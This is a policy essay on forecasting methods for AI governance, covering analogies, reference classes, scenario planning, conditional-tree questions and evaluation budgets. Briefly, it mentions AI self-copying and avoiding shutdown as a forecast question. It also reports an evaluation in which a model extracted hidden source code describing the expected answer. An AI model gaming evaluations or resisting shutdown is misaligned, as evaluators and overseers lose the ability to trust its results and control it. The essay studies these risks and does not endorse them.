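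A ministry that wants to use *AI 2027* in a workshop could write an equally detailed scenario in which AI advances more slowly, then give each scenario to half the participants before they discuss their conclusions together. Since reading one scenario moved the transport experts towards choices that suited it, officials who had read only *AI 2027* would probably favour strict rules more than they otherwise would. The ministry could also ask forecasters separately about the few steps its decision depends on, such as AI systems doing most of the research at a leading company.

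## When can analogies guide a decision?

Scenario planning requires some theory of what causes what. Under the 2013 decision tree, people who lack one should use analogies instead. Many would use analogies anyway. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites a study by Khong, who concluded that most American decisions early in the Vietnam War were based on forecasts drawn from analogies.

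People often stop at the first case that fits. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on Milford Haven, a British oil port that they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. An AI company that justifies a release by citing a year of harmless releases elsewhere makes the same kind of argument as those officials.

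### Case-based decision theory

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) turned reasoning from past cases into a formal theory of choice. A case has three parts: a problem $q$, the option $a$ that somebody chose, and the result $r$. The decision-maker faces a new problem $p$ and knows a set of cases $M$. If $s(p,q)$ is the similarity of the two problems on a scale from 0 to 1, and $u(r)$ is the value of the result, the score of an option is

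$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

This looks like the expected-value formula, but the similarities don't have to add up to one. The sum for each option covers only the cases in which somebody chose that option, so nobody has to imagine how it would have turned out in the other cases.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's book *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* adds a third category, "structural ignorance", to Knight's risk and uncertainty. It covers situations where people cannot easily list the ways the world might turn out, let alone give them probabilities. A couple hiring a nanny can't foresee everything that might go wrong with each candidate, so they ask previous employers and give the most weight to reports from families like their own. Gilboa and Schmeidler present the theory as a complement to expected value, which they still prefer where the possible outcomes are clear.

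In the 1990s, Americans who wanted to send troops to Bosnia cited the Gulf War, and their opponents cited Vietnam. A formula that weights past cases by similarity would include both wars. But it would leave out any war that nobody remembered, so an honest person can still reach a biased answer because some cases are easier to recall than others.

### The sum and the average

Suppose a government is considering whether to license developers of advanced AI. Officials find three past licensing schemes for other technologies, rate how closely each one resembles the AI problem, and score its results out of ten.

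| Past scheme | Similarity | Result | Similarity × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 |

The sum is 7.6. The officials could instead divide this by the total similarity to get a weighted average:

$$V(a) = \frac{\sum s(p,q)\,u(r)}{\sum s(p,q)} = \frac{7.6}{1.5} \approx 5.1$$

The alternative to licensing is to make companies disclose their test results. Officials know of one comparable disclosure rule, with a similarity of 0.9 and a result of 5.5. Disclosure therefore has a sum of 4.95 (0.9 × 5.5) and an average of 5.5, so licensing ranks higher by the sum but disclosure ranks higher by the average.

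The sum favors options that people have tried often. If officials found a fourth licensing scheme with a similarity of 0.5 and a poor result of 1, licensing's sum would rise to 8.1 even though its average would fall to about 4. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore subtract an aspiration level, the result the decision-maker would find satisfactory, from each result, so that results below it count against an option. With the original three schemes and an aspiration level of 5, licensing's sum falls to 0.1, below disclosure's 0.45. But licensing would still win if the aspiration level were below about 4.4, and the theory doesn't specify what the level should be.

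The average has a different flaw in that it ignores how much evidence there is. If there were only one scheme, with a similarity of 0.01 and a result of 9, licensing would still score 9. According to the book, the average is more plausible when very similar problems keep recurring, and less convincing when all the cases are remote. Most precedents for AI are remote, so anyone who uses the average should also report the total similarity.

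If an official persuades the others that the third scheme is much more like AI than they thought, and they raise its similarity from 0.2 to 0.7, licensing's average rises to about 6.1 and overtakes disclosure. Any similarity above about 0.39 would have been enough. The ranking changes only because of the new similarity rating, since nobody has learned anything new about how the schemes turned out.

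Those ratings need a justification, because any two things are alike in some way. *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, a law review article, gives the example of a green hat and a green truck. As in the McDonald's example, deciding which similarities matter requires at least a partial causal model. Anyone using an analogy needs to compare the options as well as the problems. In the book's example, driving on the left in New York is more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left there, because both go against traffic. Similarly, a strict disclosure rule may have more in common with a strict licence than an unenforced licence does.

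### Tests on conflicts and a space mission

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a standoff between two countries over a dam. They disguised any conflicts that experts might have recognised. The experts described as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of three to six possible outcomes of the conflict they were forecasting. The researchers used the outcome of the conflict rated most similar as the forecast. Other experts chose an outcome without listing analogies.

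Across eight conflicts, unaided experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time and forecasts from structured analogies 46% (Green and Armstrong, 2007, *Structured analogies for forecasting*). Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Analogies did better in seven of the conflicts, but in the nurses' dispute unaided experts were right 73% of the time, compared with 57% for analogies.

The best results came from experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. They were right 60% of the time, but they made only 23 forecasts. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* gives 60% as the accuracy of the method as a whole. Neither long experience as a conflict specialist nor discussing the problem with other people helped.

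Experts were also poor at using their own analogies. In 22 cases their forecasts contradicted the analogies they had listed, and they were right 25% of the time. The researchers' rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45% of the time. But when the researchers pooled all 210 analogies in four ways, accuracy fell to 39–40%. This is some evidence against using every case, as case-based decision theory does. In the licensing example, the closest scheme alone scores 6, so the rule that worked best in the study would favour licensing over disclosure.

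The study covered only eight conflicts, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can recall several similar disputes may be better forecasters for other reasons.

A later test gives weaker support. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked management students to predict how fully a disguised European space mission would meet its objectives, choosing from five answers. Students were right 22.6% of the time unaided and 27.3% after recalling analogies. Those percentages match 12 right answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the analogies seem to have produced no additional right answers. Groups that discussed their analogies in a long meeting were right 57.1% of the time, which matches four groups out of seven. But the same students had already considered the mission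 twice that week, and the groups had internet access, so the analogies may not be why they did better.

### Tests on investments and films

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) ran two tests closer to business decisions. For private-equity investments, a reference class (a whole set of comparable past cases) did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker.

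Courtney and colleagues describe the other test, which was on the revenues of 19 films with a wide release. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features, then rated how similar the film was to earlier ones. The forecast was the average of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by similarity, which is the same calculation as $V(a)$ above. On average, this method was twice as accurate as expert opinion and standard regression, and it was especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

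In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo said that forecasts combining similarity ratings with facts such as a film's budget were off by 25% on average. He recalled a studio head who guessed that his own average error was 100% and who never used more than two comparisons. The studio head turned down Lovallo's offer of a free trial because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen other films. Managers and ministers may also avoid structured analogies because the method leaves a record of what they knew.

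Nineteen films is a small sample in a business where a few hits earn much of the money. The film researcher Stephen Follows cites a 1999 paper that found film revenues so heavy-tailed that forecasts of them have "zero precision". One unexpected blockbuster could have made the 19-film result look much worse.

### Reference-class forecasts of projects

Reference-class forecasting starts from the whole distribution of results in a set of past cases. In *The outside view*, Collins recommends adjusting cautiously from there if the new case has unusual features. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a new school curriculum with a team that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After the team made its estimates, he asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years.

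Suppose a company estimates that a data centre will cost $10 billion, and finds ten comparable projects with overruns of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 150%. Half of them overran by more than 25%, so a budget of $12.5 billion has roughly an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten overran by 60% or less, so the company would need to budget $16 billion for about an 80% chance.

Project plans can be badly wrong. According to strategy+business' *Looking Outside*, Boston's Big Dig, which put a highway under the city, finished nearly a decade late and almost $12 billion over budget. Bangkok's Skytrain attracted less than half the passengers its planners expected. Lovallo reports that Britain requires transport projects to use a reference class, a set of similar past projects. The failures in Boston and Bangkok don't show how much better a forecast based on a reference class would be.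 Green and Armstrong describe one small experiment, by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, that makes this comparison. The 123 participants predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and those who first recalled similar tasks were about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

The tests differ in how much they can tell someone deciding about AI.

| Test | Closest AI question | Main difference |
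|---|---|---|
| Conflicts (Green and Armstrong) | Will a company or a government give in to a demand? | AI disputes may involve higher stakes and more secrecy |
| Space mission (Litsiou and colleagues) | Will a large technical project meet its aims? | One mission, judged by students |
| Film revenue (Lovallo and colleagues) | How well will a new AI product sell? | Few comparable products, and rapid growth |
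| Project time and cost | What will a data centre cost? | Newer equipment and larger demands for power |

Data centres are the closest match because they are construction projects. None of these tests covered whether a safety rule would work or whether a new model would be dangerous, which are the questions governments most often use analogies to answer.

### A procedure that limits cherry-picking

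Lovallo advises everyone involved, including the most senior decision-maker, to agree on the cases before seeing the answer. Otherwise, a minister who dislikes the result can send officials back to find better precedents. For the licensing decision, the full procedure might be:

1. Write down the options, what counts as a good result, and the rule for combining the cases.
2. Choose a search rule that doesn't mention success, such as "every national licensing scheme for a hazardous technology since 1950", and collect what it finds.
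3. Look specifically for schemes that governments abandoned, since these leave fewer reports behind.
4. Have several people rate similarity separately, using the same list of features and, if possible, descriptions that leave out the results.
5. Recalculate the answer without each case in turn, and with the highest and lowest ratings anyone gave.

Collecting the cases can be quick. Lovallo says Colonel Kalev Sepp assembled 53 past counterinsurgencies within three days during the Iraq War. Abandoned schemes are worth searching for because including them can change the answer a lot. Adding two, each with a similarity of 0.5 and a result of 0, would reduce licensing's average from 5.1 to about 3.

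The last step produces this table for the original three schemes, with disclosure fixed at 5.5:

| Change | Licensing's average | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | Disclosure |
| Leave out the first scheme | 4.0 | Disclosure |
| Leave out the second scheme | 6.6 | Licensing |
| Leave out the third scheme | 4.5 | Disclosure |
| Raise the third similarity to 0.7 | 6.1 | Licensing |

Officials should now find out why the second scheme failed and whether the same thing could happen with AI. They should also be suspicious of the 5.5, because it rests entirely on one case.

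### What AI analogies claim to transfer

Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies for AI and warns against using them in law and policy without thinking through what they imply. A policy argument usually depends on only one shared feature, though many of the analogies sound like claims that AI as a whole resembles something else.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking of either a race between states or international inspection. The comparison with a race holds up fairly well, because a government can speed up out of fear of a rival even when the fear is mistaken. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. The comparison with inspection holds up less well, because inspectors can measure uranium but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy the file. Large collections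 of AI chips are easier to find and count, so the inspection comparison works better for training large models than for controlling them once they are trained.

**Aviation and drug approval** are precedents for testing a product before the public uses it. A drug company tests a fixed substance, at a stated dose, on patients like those who will later take it. Trials in stages still make sense for AI, but passing them proves less, because users may later connect the model to new tools and use it for purposes the testers never considered. Aviation is also a precedent for learning from accidents and for safety cases, though other industries used safety cases first. Learning from harm is harder in AI, because a company may never hear that somebody used its model to plan a crime, whereas a plane crash is hard to miss.

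The tobacco analogy is mostly about how companies behave. Tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that their own researchers had recognised. The analogy supports requiring AI companies to disclose what they know, even if AI turns out to be far less harmful than smoking. It doesn't support a ban or a heavy tax, because the case for those depends on how harmful AI is.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the tobacco analogy in this limited way. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it from a group of academics and policy experts after he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The group compared AI with the early internet, whose designers made choices that were hard to reverse, and with tobacco and energy companies that knew more about their products' harms than the public did. It recommended more transparency, independent assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for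 reporting incidents.

The comparisons make these recommendations plausible, but they are illustrations and not a structured analogy, because the report did not rate its cases for similarity or combine them by a stated rule. In most of the cases, more openness or earlier attention would have helped. A fuller set would include disclosure rules that achieved little, such as privacy notices that hardly anyone reads, and early rules that outlived their purpose. These weaknesses matter less for an inexpensive measure like whistleblower protection, where the state loses little if the analogy proves wrong, than they would for licensing.

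Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption by businesses. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades even if the methods improve quickly. American factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines and the work around them. Hospitals, banks and courts will also have to change their procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before they can hand much of their work over to AI.

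The electricity analogy assumes that people will continue to do the reorganising. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system might be able to plan its own introduction, write the software and train the staff. Companies also get AI through computers they already own. The analogy is a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it can't set a minimum time for adoption. It is a weaker guide to dangerous abilities, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

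### Which reference class?

The same AI question can fit several classes of past events. A forecaster interested in jobs could look at general technologies such as electricity, at machines that replaced one occupation, or at periods when many workers lost their jobs at once. *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class and rejects the other's. It quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who takes the outside view seems to reach a different class and a different answer. The economist Robin Hanson replies that he never claimed there was one true analogy. He prefers categories that people have already tested on other problems to ones invented for the argument.

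Hanson's preference rules out some convenient reference classes, but several usually remain. A narrow class has closer matches but fewer cases than a broad one. Suppose two of three very similar schemes succeeded (67%), compared with 12 of 60 loosely similar ones (20%). Adding one failed scheme to each class would reduce the first rate to 50% and barely change the second. Reporting both rates is more honest than choosing one, and if the decision would be the same at either rate, the choice between the classes doesn't matter.

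A more basic objection is that AI has no precedent. *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue with Plato, argues that Kahneman generalised across cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while people who apply his method to big questions generalise across processes that work in entirely different ways. School curriculums closely resemble one another, but a machine that can do research better than people may be unlike anything in the historical record.

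Lovallo says he has always been able to find a reference class for a problem by describing it a little more abstractly. That is true, but the resulting class can be too broad to guide a decision. For example, thousands of new technologies have worried people, and most did not end in disaster. We can learn almost nothing from that record about a technology whose dangers would come from its own decisions.

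A better reply is to divide the question. Even if AI as a whole is new, the organisations that buy it, regulate it and compete over it are not:

- *Diffusion.* Electricity, computers and the internet show how long businesses take to reorganise around a new technology, and which ones do it first.
- *Regulation.* Drugs, aircraft and chemicals show how long governments take to act on evidence of harm, and how often companies get round the rules.
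- *Racing.* Nuclear weapons and missiles show how states respond when they believe a rival is ahead, and how often they misjudge the rival's progress.

Each part needs its own cases and similarity ratings. A government might rate the similarity of past chemical regulation at 0.7 when estimating how long a new agency will take to hire inspectors, but at 0.1 when estimating whether those inspectors will understand what they find.

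There are no good precedents for how a system more capable than its overseers would behave. HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* describes a later model by Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson in which people use both theories and past cases to judge how likely an outcome is. The weight they give each depends partly on how well their theories have done so far and how similar the cases are. For this part of the AI question, both deserve little weight, because the cases are not very similar and the theories have hardly any track record. Adding more analogies would not change that, but testing the systems themselves might.

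## Does combining the methods help?

Forecasting and scenario planning each have supporters who distrust the other method. Vipul Naik (2014), in *Claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that people trying to understand AI progress should put most of their effort into scenarios. He first pointed out that informed people disagreed widely. In a 2009 conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Given this disagreement, Naik thought it more useful to work out what each of several futures would mean than to forecast.

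Naik also warned that a number can look rigorous when it isn't. An expert who types a date into an online survey may hardly have thought about it, but writing a detailed scenario forces her to consider how one development leads to another. He added that other fields, such as climate science, energy and budget planning, rely more on scenarios the further ahead they look.

This last reason is weak, since Naik acknowledged that people may like scenarios partly because they are afraid of being proved wrong. Wide disagreement doesn't rule out numbers either. Naik supported his case by quoting the view that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. That view is a quantitative forecast, though a wide one. His point about careless numbers is stronger, but it also supports asking forecasters to think harder.

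One reader replied that this looked like a false choice and asked why people wouldn't use both methods. The reader also suggested that neither might be any good, and asked whether the resulting understanding would change what anyone did.

Naik's other work on scenarios supports doing both. When planners name the early signs of a scenario, they make a conditional prediction that the scenario becomes more likely if those signs appear. When they put several events in one story, they imply that those events tend to occur together. Some handbooks advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability, such as 25%, 35% and 40%, which requires estimating probabilities. Scenario planners therefore already make forecasts, but seldom in a form that anyone can score.

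### From stories to questions

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposed a way to combine scenarios and forecasts. They thought scenarios gave too broad a view of the future and forecasts gave too narrow a view. For example, RAND had just published four scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. These cover almost everything that could happen, so they are little help to an official choosing a policy.

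Forecasters can estimate the chance that a naval clash will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but they can't score an answer to "How much will China threaten American interests?" That question fails what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. Even on questions that pass, when the event is three to five years away, the best forecasters do little better than guessing.

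The proposed solution is a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. For the scenario of a triumphant China, the questions included whether China would control the Taiwan-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America in Africa. If the forecasts for a whole cluster moved in the same direction, the United States might reconsider its strategy.

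Intelligence agencies already watch for warning signs, such as large troop movements. But analysts who have imagined a future tend to see evidence for it, especially when the signs are vague. A precise forecasting question leaves less room for interpretation, and the forecast can change before the event happens.

The growth question shows how hard it is to choose useful questions. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, so the answer was no, but growth above 10% was unlikely on any path. Suppose such growth had a 4% chance if China was heading for triumph and a 1% chance otherwise. A planner who gave the triumphant path a 25% probability should have lowered it only to 24.4%.

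### Five steps

RAND and Metaculus have developed this idea into a method called integrated strategic forecasting. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar process, which the company Cultivate Labs developed from techniques used by American intelligence agencies. The newer method has five steps:

1. *Scope the problem.* Project managers and the officials who will use the results agree on the topic, the aims and the timetable.
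2. *Break down the scenarios.* Experts write scenarios in the usual way. They then list the drivers behind each one and the signals that would show a driver at work, and turn the signals into questions that somebody can settle. They keep the questions whose answers would be most informative.
3. *Map the questions.* The team arranges them by driver and signal, and decides which deserve attention first.
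4. *Feed the forecasts back.* Analysts use the forecasters' probabilities and reasons to revise the scenarios. If an answer contradicts a key assumption, they look at the breakdown again.
5. *Brief and repeat.* Analysts show officials the revised scenarios in time for the next budget or policy review, then start again.

### One scenario, worked through

The government deciding when to start its AI safety rules had four futures, in which progress was fast or slow and companies either let inspectors test unreleased models or refused. This table reduces the future with fast progress and no inspections to a single question.

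| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Story | AI improves fast, companies refuse inspection, and the government learns of new abilities from the news |
| Driver | Competition between AI companies |
| Signal | A company skips a promised inspection in order to release sooner |
| Question | Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will any company that signed the testing agreement release a flagship model without first giving the national institute ten working days' access to it? |

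To pass the clairvoyance test, the question also needs a definition of "flagship model" and a named record of who had access and when.

The planners then give each future $i$ a weight $w_i$ and estimate $\ell_i$, the chance of a "yes" in that future. If the answer is yes, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j}$$

For a "no", they replace each $\ell$ with $1-\ell$. The starting weights and the chances below are invented.

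| Future | Weight now | Chance of "yes" | Weight after "yes" | Weight after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, companies allow tests | 30% | 10% | 13% | 35% |
| Fast, companies refuse | 20% | 60% | 53% | 10% |
| Slow, companies allow tests | 35% | 5% | 8% | 43% |
| Slow, companies refuse | 15% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

The weights apply to the four broad combinations, not to the detailed stories. The planners also have to set a cutoff between slow and fast, and count every mixed response from companies as either allowing tests or refusing them.

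The government can update its weights before the answer arrives in June. These figures imply a 23% chance of a "yes". If forecasters hear that a company is rushing a release and raise that chance to 40%, the weight on the second future becomes $0.4 \times 53\% + 0.6 \times 10\%$, or about 27%. This assumes that the news changes the weight only by changing the chance of a "yes".

A "yes" would raise the total weight on fast progress from 50% to 66%. With the scores in the earlier regret table, building evaluation capacity is the best choice at either figure. But a "yes" would also raise the weight on companies refusing inspection from 35% to 79%. Evaluation capacity is of little use if inspectors can't get in, so the government would have good reason to make access compulsory. The analysts would miss this if they looked only at the odds of fast progress.

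Using a cluster of questions creates another problem, because related answers can be mistaken for separate evidence. Within the fast futures, a "yes" is six times as likely if companies refuse inspection as if they allow it, so it raises the odds of refusal from 2:3 to 4:1. If a second question is about a company that simply copies the first, another "yes" adds no evidence, and the odds should stay at 4:1 rather than rise sixfold again to 24:1. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varied questions for this reason, much as an investor would avoid shares that all rise and fall together.

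### Choosing informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make the choice of questions more systematic. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would change that estimate considerably. These events form a conditional tree, in which each event changes the probability of the next one and, finally, of extinction. The institute's staff wrote 75 precise questions based on the interviews.

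Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, here meaning how much its answer would change a person's belief on average. Using squared changes, as the Brier score does, a simple version of this measure is

$$\frac{q\,(p_1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,(p_0-p)^2}{p\,(1-p)}$$

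where $p$ is the current probability of the final outcome, $q$ is the chance that the answer is yes, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the outcome after a "yes" and a "no". The result is 0 for a useless question and 1 for a question that would settle the matter. The table gives three invented questions about an outcome with a current probability of 10%.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" | Share of uncertainty resolved |
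|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic but very unlikely | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| Likely but barely relevant | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Uncertain and relevant | 20% | 30% | 5% | 11% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of the questions from their interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The comparison favored the interview questions, because people on those platforms often choose questions that are interesting in themselves rather than ones that help predict later events.

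Even the best question resolved only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. It asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050, followed by an ineffectual response. The best question for 2030, on whether AI systems would freeze many people's assets or prevent them from voting or travelling, resolved 3.6%. The most informative question from the platforms resolved 0.3%.

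The sample was small, and the superforecasters made some of their estimates in under a minute. The measure also shows only how much people expect to change their minds. They might not do so when the event happens, or might be wrong about what it implies. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the chance of extinction given each answer.

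### Can near-term questions settle a dispute?

Two people who disagree about the distant future could agree now on what each would conclude from events in the next few years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Half were experts worried about AI and half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions, mostly due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31.

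The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament also did not materially move either side.

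One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But for the median pair of participants, even one of the top questions was expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, did not seem to matter much to the dispute.

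The gap is hard to close because even a large proportional rise in the sceptics' estimates is small in percentage points. A discovery that raised the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would close only about one of the twenty percentage points between the groups, and it would probably raise the worried experts' estimates too.

The groups disagreed mainly about what happens after 2030. Both thought that AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts. But the worried experts' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Forecasters can learn little from events before 2030 about what happens in the four centuries between those dates.

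This makes it less likely that a few good forecasts will reveal which long-term AI scenario is coming true. This problem matters less for a decision that the government will review in two years, because the forecasting questions only need to show what is likely to happen before that review.

### What probabilities can spoil

Scenario planners have a different objection. Once analysts give a future a probability of 8%, as in the table above after a "yes", a busy minister may stop thinking about it, although it might be the one for which the country is least prepared. At RAND, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war to give officials a substitute for experience they did not have, and a scenario can do this even if it is unlikely.

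Requiring precise questions can also narrow the discussion. The research centre CSET ran a pilot project, Foretell, that linked broad scenarios about technology and security to near-term forecasts by a crowd. CSET's *Future Indices* quotes Tetlock and two colleagues, who admit that questions precise enough to settle rigorously can't be "big" ones. Whether AI companies will gain too much influence over ministers could matter a great deal to a safety law, but the question would fail the clairvoyance test, so it might not appear on a map of forecastable questions.

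Planners can limit this damage by testing every option against every future before anyone sees the weights. They can also keep a short list of important issues that nobody has found a good question for. If one future's weight falls very low, they should consider writing new scenarios that divide the likelier futures more finely, while keeping the unlikely one if it would be disastrous.

### Cost and evidence

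No published trial seems to have tested whether people make better decisions with scenarios and forecasts together than with either alone. Existing studies measured accuracy, changes in experts' views, or how informative forecasters thought the questions were. A method could do well on all of these and still not improve decisions, for example if nobody with authority reads the results.

fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a note from an American foreign policy think tank, cites a study of two government forecasting efforts which found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts. The note concludes that there is too little research or experience to know whether forecasting can become part of making policy. A government could find out by giving some teams scenarios, some teams forecasts and some teams both, then asking all of them to divide the same budget among possible emergencies.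 After a year or two, it could compare how well each team had prepared for what happened, though it would need many teams and many emergencies to separate skill from luck.

The work is also expensive. The conditional trees project took 17 months, and McCaslin and colleagues think such an intensive process suits only especially valuable topics with ample research funding. They suggest holding shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, and using language models to help write and filter the questions. If AI systems really do forecast as well as superforecasters, forecasts may soon cost very little, but experts would still have to judge which questions matter. A ministry with a small budget could interview four or five people who disagree, write one question from each interview, and look at the forecasts before each annual review.

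## Which methods suit AI policy decisions?

A government's AI decisions depend on things that are not equally predictable, so it has to use different methods for different decisions. For example, it may know almost nothing about when general AI will arrive but still be sure that it will need people to test new models next year.

| Decision | How predictable | Type of question | Method that fits |
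|---|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on evaluating AI models | The need is nearly certain, the workload less so | Range | Decision analysis, checked against several scenarios |
| When safety rules should apply | About a year ahead at best | Threshold on a range | An adaptive plan with triggers |
| How to prepare for job losses | A year or two ahead, where good data exist | Range, possibly with separate regimes | An adaptive plan based on observed effects |
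| How to prepare for an AI emergency | Hardly at all, though the powers needed are easier to foresee | Separate outcomes that nobody can list in full | Many scenarios without probabilities |

### Policies that depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND review rated the signals of approaching general AI, advise governments to separate policies that help in every future from those that make sense only if AI develops at a certain speed. Technical staff, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if progress is fast, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it is slow. A government that adopts either policy should state its assumption about speed and arrange to check it.

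The review also matches each area of policy to its own signal:

- Security policy should respond to demonstrated abilities. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so officials have to test it before its release.
- Innovation policy should not depend on any date, because research programmes and training take years and it is costly to stop and restart them.
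- Labour policy can respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs, lower wages or higher productivity.

The advice on innovation is the least convincing. A subsidy that speeds up AI doesn't help in every future, because it makes things worse if dangerous abilities develop faster than safeguards. Support for safety research comes closer to helping in all of them.

Sarma and colleagues also discuss whether to plan for short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early will only have paid for testers and monitoring sooner than necessary, and it can use them anyway.

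But preparing early for a speculative future uses money that could go to present problems. Premature rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may hold back open models and defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never attempted. People can also use the argument for preparing early to justify almost any expense, since they can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

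A break-even calculation deals with that last objection, and the others apply mainly to restrictions. Sarma and colleagues would look for actions that are worthwhile on any timeline. This settles the question for testers but not for licences, because a government considering licences still has to decide when to impose them.

### Funding evaluation capacity

Scenarios can help a government decide what sort of testing to buy, but officials can set the size of the budget by estimating a range for next year's workload and applying the newsvendor rule. If being a week short of testing does four times as much harm as paying for an unused week, they should fund enough capacity to meet demand in 80% of cases. They will probably need to hire before they are sure of the workload, because testers take time to train.

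Recent evaluations suggest that a government has to budget for new tests every year, as well as for staff, because a set of tests soon becomes obsolete. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) were also becoming harder to measure.

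Testers also need access to models, and companies currently set the terms. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account of GPT-5.6 Sol. A legal right to test models and publish the results would cost a government little and be useful however fast AI progresses.

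### How much evidence should come before rules?

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may have no protection when AI develops a dangerous ability. The group published two updates in late 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report.

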